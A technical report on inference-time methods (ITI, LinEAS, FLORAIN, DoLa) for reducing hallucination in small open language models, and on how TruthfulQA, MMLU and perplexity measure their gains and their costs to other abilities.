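# Improving the factual accuracy of small open language models at inference time, and what it costs in other abilities

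## How inference-time interventions work and how they are scored

An inference-time intervention changes how a trained language model computes or selects its output without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. People use such interventions to alter a model's tone or its willingness to refuse, but this report covers those that try to improve factual accuracy by reducing hallucination, the fluent production of statements that are false or unsupported by the material at hand. One well-known method from 2023 is called Inference-Time Intervention, abbreviated below as ITI to distinguish it from the general class.

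The models are small, with up to about 8 billion parameters (weights), and open, meaning anyone can download those weights.

### One question through a transformer

The correct answer to "What is the capital of Washington State?" is Olympia, and the tempting wrong answer is Seattle. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used these two names to motivate a decoding method, and they can also illustrate the whole path from question to answer.

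The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each layer of the model then adds its output to the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and much of the early work used, has 32 layers.

Each layer holds two modules. One contains a set of attention heads working side by side, and each head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. This is how the position at the end of the question comes to hold something about "capital" and "Washington". The other module, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the attention step as

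$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \,\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream at layer $l$, $P$ maps it into the smaller space of head $h$, Att brings in information from the other tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back. The formula leaves out the MLP, which adds its own term. The plus sign means that each head adds to the stream without overwriting it. Someone outside the model can add a vector to the stream in the same way.

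After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Suppose "Seattle" and "Olympia" are single tokens with logits of 5.0 and 4.5. "Seattle" is then $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as probable as "Olympia". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model prints "Seattle". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would sometimes print "Olympia". Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Because every later token builds on the earlier ones, an early mistake may lead to a fluent sentence about the wrong city.

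Because all layers write to the same stream, a researcher can apply the output matrix at a middle layer to get a provisional prediction, a technique known as the logit lens. In the illustration by Chuang and colleagues, "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while the probability of "Olympia" rises only in the upper layers. One example is thin evidence about how models store facts in general, but it explains the hope behind much of this research that the right token may already be a likely candidate and a small intervention might be enough to select it.

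### Where the push can come

In the example, half a logit separates the wrong answer from the right one, and a method can close that gap in several places. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and sorts the methods by what they change. Some change the input, usually by adding retrieved documents. This gives the model new evidence without changing how it computes, so input changes are relevant below only where a method depends on a document in the prompt.

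The earliest place to intervene inside the model is its activations, the vectors that its layers compute. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way, and the steering strength, usually written α, sets how far. ITI adds such vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. If the direction matches the one that separates true from false statements inside the model, the logit of "Olympia" should rise relative to that of "Seattle". Side effects are to be expected, because the later layers process the shifted vector as ordinary input and the same shift applies to other questions, such as those about arithmetic.

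Other methods leave the model's computation unchanged and rescore the candidates for the next token. Contrastive decoding chooses tokens by how much more probable they are under one prediction than under a reference prediction. The reference can come from a smaller model, the same model with a document removed from the prompt, or, in DoLa, one of the model's earlier layers.

A system can also act after the model has written a claim, such as "Seattle is the capital of Washington", by checking it against a source, rewriting it or deleting it. Or the system can decline to answer, in which case any accuracy figure should be reported with coverage, the share of questions the system answered.

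Huang's review assigns 48 of the 116 works to internal states, 23 to token scores, 5 to claim revision and 3 to the decision to answer. The review deliberately emphasises activation steering, so the counts are weak evidence of how research effort in the field is divided among these points.

### Why open weights, and why small models

Methods that act deeper inside the model need more access to it. Checking a finished claim requires only the text, which any commercial service returns. Contrastive decoding needs the logits, DoLa needs readouts from intermediate layers, and steering needs hooks, pieces of code that alter activations while the model runs. If a service returns only text, the only usable methods are checks on finished text and refusals. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), a large retest of three steering methods, used only open models for the same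 reason.

Another reason to intervene at inference time in small models is that the alternatives take more computation. Chuang and colleagues measured 45.4 milliseconds per token for LLaMA-7B and 321.6 for LLaMA-65B, about seven times as long. The larger model solved 51.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and the smaller one 10.8%. Someone whose hardware can't run more than 7 billion parameters can't get that improvement by switching models. They could fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on new examples, but that takes data and computing time. DoLa raised the 7B model's time per token by only 6%, and Li and colleagues estimate that ITI adds almost no computation, since it only adds one constant vector per layer. With so little overhead, even a modest gain in accuracy would be worthwhile, provided it is real and the model's other abilities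 don't suffer.

Most of the evidence comes from models that are old by late-2026 standards. ITI and DoLa were both first tested on the original LLaMA family. The small models in Da Silva and colleagues' retest of DoLa were LLaMA 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B v0.1, OLMo 7B and Qwen 2 7B, all from 2023 or 2024. These results may not carry over to newer models, because the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant now often targets truthfulness directly, which could leave fewer errors for an intervention to correct.

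### What "training-free" covers

Authors often call these methods training-free, and the label hides real differences in the work needed before anyone can use them. Huang distinguishes four levels of preparation:

| Level | What happens before use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the method uses existing components directly | Context-aware decoding, which compares predictions with and without a document |
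| T1 | Calibration examples supply statistics, a threshold or a setting, with no fitted predictor | DoLa |
| T2 | Someone fits an auxiliary probe, controller or retriever | ITI |
| T3 | The model's own weights change | Fine-tuning |

DoLa is at T1 because, although it fits no parameters, Chuang and colleagues used validation data to choose which range of layers to compare, from two candidate ranges for the 7B model and up to four for larger ones. ITI requires more fitting. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small linear classifier, for every attention head in every layer, using question-and-answer pairs labeled as true or false. They then intervened only on the heads whose probes classified best.

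Huang's review takes 44 methods as its core, 32 at T0 and 12 at T1, and treats ITI as an outside comparison. From here on, this report uses "training-free" more loosely, for any method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, including those at T2. When somebody moves to a new model, a T0 method should run at once, while ITI needs labelled examples, new probes and a search for the right strength. Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 labelled samples are enough to find truthful heads and directions.

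### True of the world, or true to the document

Accuracy can mean faithfulness to the context given to the model or factual correctness. Suppose a museum's 2019 brochure names Anna Berg as director, but Luis Ortiz has since replaced her. If a user pastes in the brochure and asks who runs the museum, "Anna Berg" is faithful to the context but factually wrong, while "Luis Ortiz" is factually correct but unsupported by the brochure. If the user asks who runs the museum *according to the brochure*, Berg is the right answer.

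Huang opens with a case like this because it determines what an intervention should reward. An answer is factually correct if it agrees with the world, and context-faithful if it agrees with the supplied document, whether or not the document is right. A contrastive decoder could compare the model's predictions with and without the brochure. The brochure probably raises the likelihood of "Berg" more than that of any other name, so the decoder promotes it. The same output then counts as an improvement when answers are graded against the document, but as a new error when they are graded against the world. A reported gain in "accuracy" therefore means little until the reader knows which of the two was measured.

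### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the dominant test in this literature. It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot or smash a mirror. It targets imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model produces because they are likely under the text it learned from. To make the test hard, Lin, Hilton and Evans tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 of the 817 questions. They wrote the rest without this filtering.

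This makes TruthfulQA a narrow test. It tests whether a model repeats superstitions and urban legends much more than whether it can recall facts such as the population of a town. Lin and colleagues themselves caution that a high score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain, and that the questions do not cover long articles or extended conversations.

In the main version, the model writes an answer, which counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to all 817 questions is therefore perfectly truthful, so the test also scores whether an answer is informative. An informative answer reduces the uncertainty that the question raised. The best GPT-3 setting in the original study was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for the human participant.

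When asked about the effects of red shoes, LLaMA-33B answered "I have no comment" and scored 1.0 for truth and 0.0 for information. With DoLa, the same model claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide, and scored 0.0 for truth and 1.0 for information. A score that requires both truth and information gives each answer zero. That is defensible, but it penalizes declining to answer as much as answering falsely, and for a user asking about a drug dose, a false answer would be worse.

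The joint score, often written true\*informative, also has to be computed answer by answer, not by multiplying the two averages. The clearest case in Chuang and colleagues' results table is plain LLaMA-33B, though it is well above the small range. It was truthful on 62.5% of questions and informative on 69.0%. Multiplying those averages would give 43.1%, but the reported joint score is 31.7% because the truthful and informative answers were largely different ones.

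In the same table, contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the reference raised the 33B model's truthfulness to 81.5%, largely because 62.7% of its answers were "I have no comment", a refusal that the prompt itself supplies. Its joint score of 36.7% appears five points better than the plain model's, but it equals the method's truthfulness score multiplied by its informativeness score of 45.0%. The joint scores for contrastive decoding on the 13B and 65B models also match the products of their averages, while none of those for plain LLaMA or DoLa do. If these three scores are products of averages, the true share of answers that are both truthful and informative could be as low as 26.5% for the 33B model, which would be below the plain model's score. The shares of refusals and informative answers add up to 107.7%, so the automatic judge apparently rated some refusals as informative.

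That judge is a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on human ratings. It predicted human verdicts on truthfulness with 90 to 96% accuracy for models not included in its training data. Li and colleagues compared it with their own blind ratings of LLaMA-7B's answers and found that it slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. Da Silva and colleagues note that OpenAI has since stopped offering the GPT-3 models the judge was built on, and they reported only multiple-choice results. Newer scores for generated answers must come from a different judge, so comparing them with the 2023 figures is risky.

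### The multiple-choice scores

In the multiple-choice versions the model writes nothing. The evaluator feeds in the question with each reference answer in turn and computes the answer's likelihood from the probabilities of its tokens. Three scores follow from these likelihoods:

- MC1 sets one true answer against several false ones and gives credit if the true one is the most likely.
- MC2 allows several true answers and takes their share of the total likelihood.
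- MC3 concerns ranking: evaluators usually compute it as the share of true answers that are more likely than every false one.

For example, a question might have two true answers with normalised likelihoods of 0.40 and 0.10, and two false ones with 0.30 and 0.20. MC2 is 0.50, and MC3 is also 0.50 because one of the two true answers is more likely than both false ones. MC1 is 1 if the designated true answer is the one at 0.40. If an intervention moves the true answers to 0.50 and 0.12 and the false ones to 0.22 and 0.16, MC2 rises to 0.62, but MC1 and MC3 don't change and greedy decoding might well produce the same sentence as before. Because MC2 can change without any change in how the answers rank, it varies more smoothly than MC1 but is also easier to improve without changing what a user would read.

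A second weakness of multiple choice is that the options can give away the answer. Many of TruthfulQA's false options are paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out tends to be the true one. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one true and one false option. Scores on the old and new versions correlated very highly across the models they plotted, and nearly all models did better on the new one. If the models had been exploiting the extra options, one would expect them to do worse on it.

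The objection applies less to the work on interventions, because ITI and DoLa used the original procedure, which shows the model one answer at a time. The trick works only if the model sees all the options together, which has become a common way to run the test.

A more important issue is that two of the methods were tuned on TruthfulQA questions, although Lin and colleagues meant the benchmark for models that had not been tuned on them in any way. Li and colleagues learned their directions from one part of the questions and tested on the rest, and Chuang and colleagues chose their layer range with a similar split. Neither procedure leaks the test answers, but both let the method adapt to the benchmark's peculiar style, an advantage the unmodified model doesn't have.

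### The other tests

FACTOR is the usual second test of factuality. Each item has a long passage and four possible continuations, only one of which is factually correct. The score is the share of items where the model assigns the highest probability to the correct continuation. The passages come from news and Wikipedia, so the facts are more ordinary than TruthfulQA's. Because the false continuations are fixed in advance, the score doesn't measure what a model would make up when writing on its own. The continuations are whole sentences, and most of their tokens carry no factual information. Chuang and colleagues suspected that this is why DoLa worked best with different layers on FACTOR than on TruthfulQA.

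Researchers also use two ordinary question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions (real Google search queries) and TriviaQA (questions from trivia enthusiasts), mostly to see whether a method that helps on TruthfulQA also helps on other benchmarks.

Tests of capability preservation check performance on tasks that the intervention was not meant to change. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences and humanities, measures broad academic knowledge but not how well a model writes. Li and colleagues used it to test whether ITI's benefit transfers, while others use it to check for lost capabilities.

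GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps of reasoning and arrive at the right number, so it can reveal faults that don't appear in a multiple-choice test. DoLa, for instance, tended to repeat earlier sentences in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty. However, a model can still reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

GSM8K and MMLU can show only a small loss when a small model already scores near the floor. LLaMA-7B got 10.8% on GSM8K, so no intervention could lower its score by more than 10.8 points. It got 35.7% on MMLU, where guessing among four options yields 25%. For such a model, "no large loss" is very weak evidence that an intervention preserved its abilities. Each score is also an average, so it can hold steady while an intervention corrects some wrong answers (measured by the repair rate) and spoils some right ones (measured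 by the harm rate).

Fluency usually gets a number of its own, perplexity, which expresses how uncertain the model is about each next token of an existing text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The quantity in the brackets is the cross-entropy, which some papers report directly. Li and colleagues measured 2.16 for plain LLaMA-7B on a sample of web text. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 8.7, meaning the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens each time. They also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the intervention has moved the next-token probabilities and is zero if they haven't changed. Both measures take little compute and can warn that an intervention has damaged the model. But most tokens in ordinary web text are easy to predict, so an average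 over them could barely move even if the model lost its ability to do arithmetic. Perplexity is also computed on text the model didn't write, so it can miss that the model has started to repeat itself in its own answers.

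## Shifting attention heads toward true answers: Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues developed ITI after finding that a simple classifier reading LLaMA-7B's activations could separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions much more reliably than the model could write true answers. They put the gap at 40 percentage points and took it as evidence that the model "knows" things it doesn't tell. Part of the gap would exist even if the activations held no information about truth, because the classifier picks between two labels and would score 50% by guessing, while the model has to generate a true answer. Still, the best classifier reached 83.3%, which shows that the activations do hold such information, and ITI is an attempt to make the model use it when answering.

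### From labelled answers to a direction

To prepare the intervention, Li and colleagues first built 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, labeled true or false, from TruthfulQA, which has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. They ran each pair through the model and recorded each attention head's output at the last token, when the model had processed the whole answer. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so each pair gives 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.

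For each head they then fitted a linear probe:

$$p_\theta(x_l^h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x_l^h \rangle)$$

Here $x_l^h$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\theta$ is a list of weights learned for that head. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid function converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the answer is true. Li and colleagues fitted the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The best probe was for the 18th head in the 14th layer, and most of the good ones were for heads in the early and middle layers.

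Next they ranked all the heads by their probes' accuracy on the held-out pairs and kept the top K. The direction in which to push each head's activations can be either the probe's weight vector or what they call the mass mean shift, which is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of each head's activations along the chosen direction, because activations vary more in some heads than in others.

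While the model answers a question, ITI adds the same vector to each selected head at every generated token:

$$\tilde{x}_l^h = x_l^h + \alpha\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h$$

The rest of the attention step runs as usual on the shifted output $\tilde{x}_l^h$. The symbol $\theta_l^h$ now stands for the chosen direction, scaled to length one, and is zero for every head outside the top K. If a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction, a strength of α = 15 moves them 3.0 along that direction.

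Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 by trying a range of values on 81 questions, a tenth of the benchmark. They had no theoretical argument for either number. A shift of 15 standard deviations pushes a single head's output well beyond anything it would normally produce. The model presumably tolerates this because fewer than 5% of its heads are shifted, and each contributes only one term to a long sum.

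ITI is training-free only in the sense that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It still requires fitting 1,024 probes, and it uses labels to choose the heads, compute the directions, and set K and α. Whether the weights change also depends partly on implementation. The added vector is the same for every question, so anyone can fold it into a constant that each layer already adds to its attention output. Li and colleagues published a version of LLaMA 2 7B edited this way.

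### What LLaMA-7B gained

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation, finding directions on each half of the questions and testing them on the other half. They searched for the best strength separately for each kind of direction, and the best for ITI was 20 instead of 15.

| Direction added | α | True\*informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Cross-entropy |
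|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 2.19 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 2.21 |
| Mass mean shift (ITI) | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 2.41 |

The true-and-informative score rose by 11.8 points, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its cross-entropy on that text rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 8.7 to 11.1.

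The random row tests whether a large enough disturbance might change the answers whatever its direction. Huang recommends this control, and ITI passed it, since a random push of the same nominal strength did almost nothing. More surprisingly, the direction that best separates true from false answers gave barely a third of the gain, so the best direction for detecting truth isn't necessarily the best one to push along. Li and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. The activations form elongated, heavily overlapping clouds, and the line that best divides two such clouds needn't be at right angles to the line joining their centres.

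Li and colleagues describe the joint score, which rose by 11.8 points, as the product of the truthful and informative scores. If they multiplied averages, informativeness fell from about 96.5% to 93.8%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative would then be between 28.1% and 31.6% before the intervention and between 38.9% and 45.1% after it, a gain of at least about 7 points. Variation between runs is a greater concern. Li and colleagues call their results "quite stable", but the standard deviation of ITI's joint score over five runs was 0.0495, which is about 5 percentage points if the figure is a fraction, as seems natural.

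The multiple-choice score rose by only 3.1 points. ITI changed the model's written answers much more than it changed which reference answer the model assigned the highest probability.

A simpler method outperformed ITI in a separate comparison where every method could use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. Putting those questions and their answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI. Combining the two raised the score to 51.4% but did not improve multiple-choice results over the prompt alone. Unlike ITI, prompting makes every request longer, but it is the better first choice for someone with a few dozen labelled questions.

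### Which answers changed

Li and colleagues printed LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI, so readers can count by hand how many ITI corrected and how many it made wrong. Without ITI, the model got 13 of the 22 questions on superstitions wrong. ITI corrected 8 of those and spoiled none of the 9 right answers. It did less well on weather questions, correcting 5 of 15 wrong answers and spoiling one of the two right ones. When asked where it never stops raining, the model answered the rain forest without ITI and the desert with it.

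Some of the successes are also doubtful. One answer counted as a repair describes winters in London and New York as similar, although the reference answer has New York colder and snowier. In another case, the original answer named two cities with more rain than Seattle, while the repaired answer gives only Seattle's annual rainfall. An answer about people born in the Year of the Snake stops before naming any personality trait and still counts as true. These few cases can't establish an error rate, but they show how a truthfulness score can rise while the answers get vaguer.

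### Turning up the strength

When Li and colleagues increased α, truthfulness rose and the model answered more questions with "I have no comment". The standard TruthfulQA prompt encourages this by instructing the model to give that reply unless it is completely certain. The joint score therefore rose while the model corrected its answers, then fell once the refusals and the damage outweighed the corrections.

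An alternative way of choosing where to intervene shows that truthfulness alone would be a misleading measure. Li and colleagues trained one probe on all heads together and shifted the individual activations to which it gave the most weight, in any head. LLaMA-7B was then truthful on 55.3% of questions, ten points better than with ITI. But the joint score was only 39.2%, and cross-entropy reached 4.01, a perplexity of about 55, which means the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary English. Shifting every head kept cross-entropy at 2.19 but gave a joint score of only 35.4%.

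Li and colleagues advise users to raise α if false answers are their main concern and to lower it if helpfulness matters as well. Whatever value the user chooses applies to every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without the intervention. A later method, LITO, varies the intervention strength by question.

The largest gains were in two chat models that other groups had made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on instructions. Alpaca's joint score doubled, from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Cross-entropy also rose more in these models, from 2.56 to 2.92 for Alpaca and from 2.63 to 3.36 for Vicuna, which more than doubles Vicuna's perplexity. Vicuna became truthful on 88.6% of questions, but its informativeness fell from 93% to about 84%, calculated by dividing the joint score by the truthfulness score.

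### Could the transfer tests have caught a loss of reasoning?

To test whether ITI helps outside TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues applied the heads, directions and settings they had learned there, unchanged, to three other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B improved on all three, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

The first two numbers come from an unusual way of scoring these benchmarks. Normally the model writes an answer. Li and colleagues instead paired each correct answer with a false one, which they had asked GPT-4 to make as plausible as possible, and checked which of the two LLaMA-7B gave a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. On Natural Questions the unmodified model scored below that, evidently because GPT-4's false answers were convincing, and ITI brought it back to about 50%. This is mild evidence that the direction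 has to do with more than superstitions, but not that the model would answer more Google queries correctly.

Neither test could have exposed damaged reasoning, because the model only had to rank two short answers. MMLU is a better test of reasoning, since some of its questions need calculation or a few steps of inference. But Li and colleagues reported only the average over all subjects, so gains elsewhere could hide a drop in mathematics. Unmodified LLaMA-7B also scores close to chance, which leaves little room for a drop to show. They attribute the MMLU gain to its question format, which resembles TruthfulQA's. If they're right, part of the gain may come from handling the format better.

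The 2023 evaluation of ITI includes no task where the model has to write out a chain of steps. ITI adds its vector at every generated token, so a slight distortion has many more chances to cause an error in a long solution than in a one-line answer. All three transfer tests also used plain LLaMA-7B, although ITI moved Alpaca and Vicuna furthest from their normal behaviour. The results are therefore compatible with either no loss of reasoning or a substantial one.

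### LinEAS and the value of a second benchmark

Later work measured both TruthfulQA and MMLU on models that score well above chance on MMLU. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) tested a variant of ITI that uses the probe's direction. On Llama 3 8B, it raised MC1 from 25.5% to 30.1% and lowered MMLU from 65.4% to 64.7%. On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, it raised MC1 from 21.1% to 24.5% and lowered MMLU from 53.1% to 51.4%. These newer models therefore showed a small MMLU loss instead of the improvement found in 2023. The comparison isn't exact, because this variant worked best on MLP layers instead of attention heads. The losses are also small partly because the experimenters chose the strength with the best MC1 among those that kept MMLU close to the level of the paper's own method.

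That method, Lin-AcT, treats steering as a transport problem: it looks for a simple map that carries the activations from false answers to where those from true answers lie. It fits the map for each layer separately. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, argue that this is a mistake, since an edit in one layer changes what all the later layers receive. Their method, LinEAS, fits the maps for all layers together. Each map rescales and shifts every activation:

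$$T_\ell(z) = \omega_\ell \odot z + b_\ell$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If every entry of ω is 1, the edit only adds the shift $b$, a constant vector like ITI's.

LinEAS learns ω and $b$ by reducing a measure of the distance between two sets of activations. For each activation, it separately sorts the values over the false answers and over the true answers, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. The loss is the sum of these averages over all activations and layers, and gradient descent reduces it over about a thousand steps. This is training, although the model's own weights don't change. In toxicity experiments with 32 examples, fitting LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the ITI variant.

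Rodríguez and colleagues ran LinEAS and Lin-AcT on TruthfulQA with either 32 or 1,024 examples for fitting and averaged the results over five random seeds:

| Model | Method and examples | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Unmodified | 37.82 | 52.14 | 74.26 |
| | Lin-AcT, 32 | 32.17 | 47.69 | 59.22 |
| | LinEAS, 32 | 40.10 | 55.74 | 73.88 |
| | Lin-AcT, 1,024 | 42.59 | 58.92 | 73.79 |
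| | LinEAS, 1,024 | 39.56 | 55.20 | 73.88 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Unmodified | 30.23 | 43.70 | 60.95 |
| | Lin-AcT, 32 | 27.22 | 42.64 | 32.10 |
| | LinEAS, 32 | 32.26 | 46.07 | 60.34 |
| | Lin-AcT, 1,024 | 32.90 | 47.17 | 60.17 |
| | LinEAS, 1,024 | 31.77 | 45.31 | 60.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unmodified | 21.18 | 33.05 | 53.03 |
| | Lin-AcT, 32 | 24.94 | 40.95 | 27.59 |
| | LinEAS, 32 | 24.21 | 38.09 | 52.08 |
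| | Lin-AcT, 1,024 | 25.65 | 39.73 | 51.40 |
| | LinEAS, 1,024 | 23.82 | 37.80 | 52.37 |

With Lin-AcT and 32 examples, Gemma 2 2B reached an MC2 of 40.95% on TruthfulQA, nearly 8 points above the unmodified model and the highest for that model in this experiment. But its MMLU score was 27.59%, close to what guessing would give. The intervention would have looked successful if it had been tested only on TruthfulQA.

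LinEAS avoided this collapse. With 32 examples, it gained between 2 and 3 points on MC1 and lost at most 1 point on MMLU, so it is the safer choice when labels are scarce. With 1,024 examples, Lin-AcT beat it on every TruthfulQA score, with similar MMLU losses. LinEAS did slightly worse with the larger set on all three models, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to be what limits it.

These MMLU results are stronger evidence than those from 2023, because Qwen-7B starts at 74%, far above chance, and the same test clearly revealed Lin-AcT's failures. But the models still answered multiple-choice questions, with five solved examples in the prompt, and didn't write out any reasoning. Rodríguez and colleagues also didn't report results for generated TruthfulQA answers, so it's unknown whether LinEAS makes a model answer more vaguely or refuse more often.

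### FLORAIN: no probes, but more fitting

*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removes the step of probing and ranking heads. Its method, FLORAIN, edits all the heads of a single layer. The researchers chose the layer by trying different ones on validation questions, and settled on layer 11 for LLaMA-7B and layer 12 for Llama 3 8B.

The idea is to mark out a region where the activations of good answers lie and to learn a map that moves other activations into it. For each question, Jiang and colleagues average the activations of the true answers and push this centre further away from the false ones. Around the centre they place an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere wide enough to hold the true answers. This takes some statistical improvisation, because Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations in the layer and TruthfulQA offers fewer than ten answers per question.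 All the ellipsoids therefore share one estimated shape. The map itself is

$$f(a) = \left(I + L(a)R^\top\right)a + s$$

where $a$ holds the layer's activations and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. The vector $s$ is a constant shift, as in ITI. The product $L(a)R^\top$ is a correction that depends on the current activations, so FLORAIN can push different questions in different ways. "Low-rank" means that $L$ and $R$ have only a few columns, which keeps the number of parameters down. Gradient descent fits the map so that the edited activations land inside the ellipsoids or as near to them as possible.

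FLORAIN is probe-free, but that doesn't mean it takes less preparation. Jiang and colleagues used 326 questions for fitting and 82 for tuning in each fold, and a learned nonlinear map is more complex than an average of differences. Under Huang's definitions, FLORAIN would belong at T2 along with ITI.

They also reran ITI, which makes it possible to compare its gains with the original ones. The table gives the change in the true\*informative score in percentage points, with the change in cross-entropy in brackets:

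| Model | ITI, 2023 | ITI, 2025 rerun | FLORAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +11.8 (+0.25) | +5.4 (+0.07) | +10.3 (+0.08) |
| Alpaca-7B | +32.6 (+0.36) | +7.3 (+0.07) | +8.2 (+0.04) |
| Vicuna-7B | +22.5 (+0.73) | +11.0 (+0.10) | +14.2 (+0.11) |
| Llama 3 8B | – | +3.0 (+0.12) | +3.9 (+0.13) |

ITI's gains shrank by half or more. Jiang and colleagues say they followed the original settings, but the much smaller rise in cross-entropy means that their version disturbed the models less. On LLaMA-7B, it looks a lot like the weaker 2023 variant that pushed activations along the probe weights, which gained 4.3 points with a cross-entropy rise of 0.05. They also used a different judge, a pair of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models. Unmodified LLaMA-7B scored 21.2% in this study and 30.5% in the earlier one, a 9-point difference on the same questions that is nearly as large as the effect ITI became known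 for.

In the 2025 study, FLORAIN beat ITI on every model with about the same increase in cross-entropy, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The advantage was clear on LLaMA-7B but under one point on Llama 3 8B, where the joint score is also hard to trust. Jiang and colleagues calculated that score by multiplying average truthfulness by average informativeness. With averages of about 49% and 76% after the intervention, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative could be anywhere from 24% to 49%. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, and FLORAIN did better on them, raising MC2 on Llama 3 8B from 49.0% to 53.7%, while ITI raised it to 49.8%.

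Prompting was again a strong baseline. Fifty worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B to 36.1% without changing the model, compared with 31.5% for FLORAIN, and combining the two gave 45.3%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 8B look unreliable. The joint score, truthfulness score and MC1 for prompting combined with ITI match those for LLaMA-7B to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

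Jiang and colleagues measured side effects only through cross-entropy and KL divergence. They call the KL values minimal, but FLORAIN raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity by about 14% for a gain of under 4 points. They did not test the method on MMLU or any reasoning task, so it is unknown whether it harms a model's mathematics or general knowledge.

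## Contrasting early and late layers: DoLa and its first results

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) rescores candidate tokens by how much their probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. Unlike ITI, it does not change the model's activations.

### Why a middle layer yields a prediction

A model learns its output matrix for use on the last layer's vector, so it isn't obvious that the same matrix should produce sensible words from an earlier layer's vector. In *interpreting GPT*, the blog post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist (2020) points out that a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the lens would then produce gibberish from the middle layers.

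Two features of transformers discourage this. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the middle layers' predictions were often wrong but plausible. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the model first favoured "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive".

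*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of open models. Normalising the vectors may also matter, because a vector's length affects how sharp the resulting probabilities are. nostalgebraist normalised the vectors before applying the output matrix, whereas the DoLa code distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, applies the matrix to the early vectors directly.

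### From two layers to one choice

DoLa starts with a set of candidate layers. For LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues split the 32 layers into a lower range, 0 to 15, and an upper range, 16 to 31. Layer 0 is the word embedding, the vector the model looks up before any layer has acted. They used only the even-numbered layers, which left eight candidates in each range. In validation, the upper range worked better for TruthfulQA and the lower range worked better for FACTOR and GSM8K.

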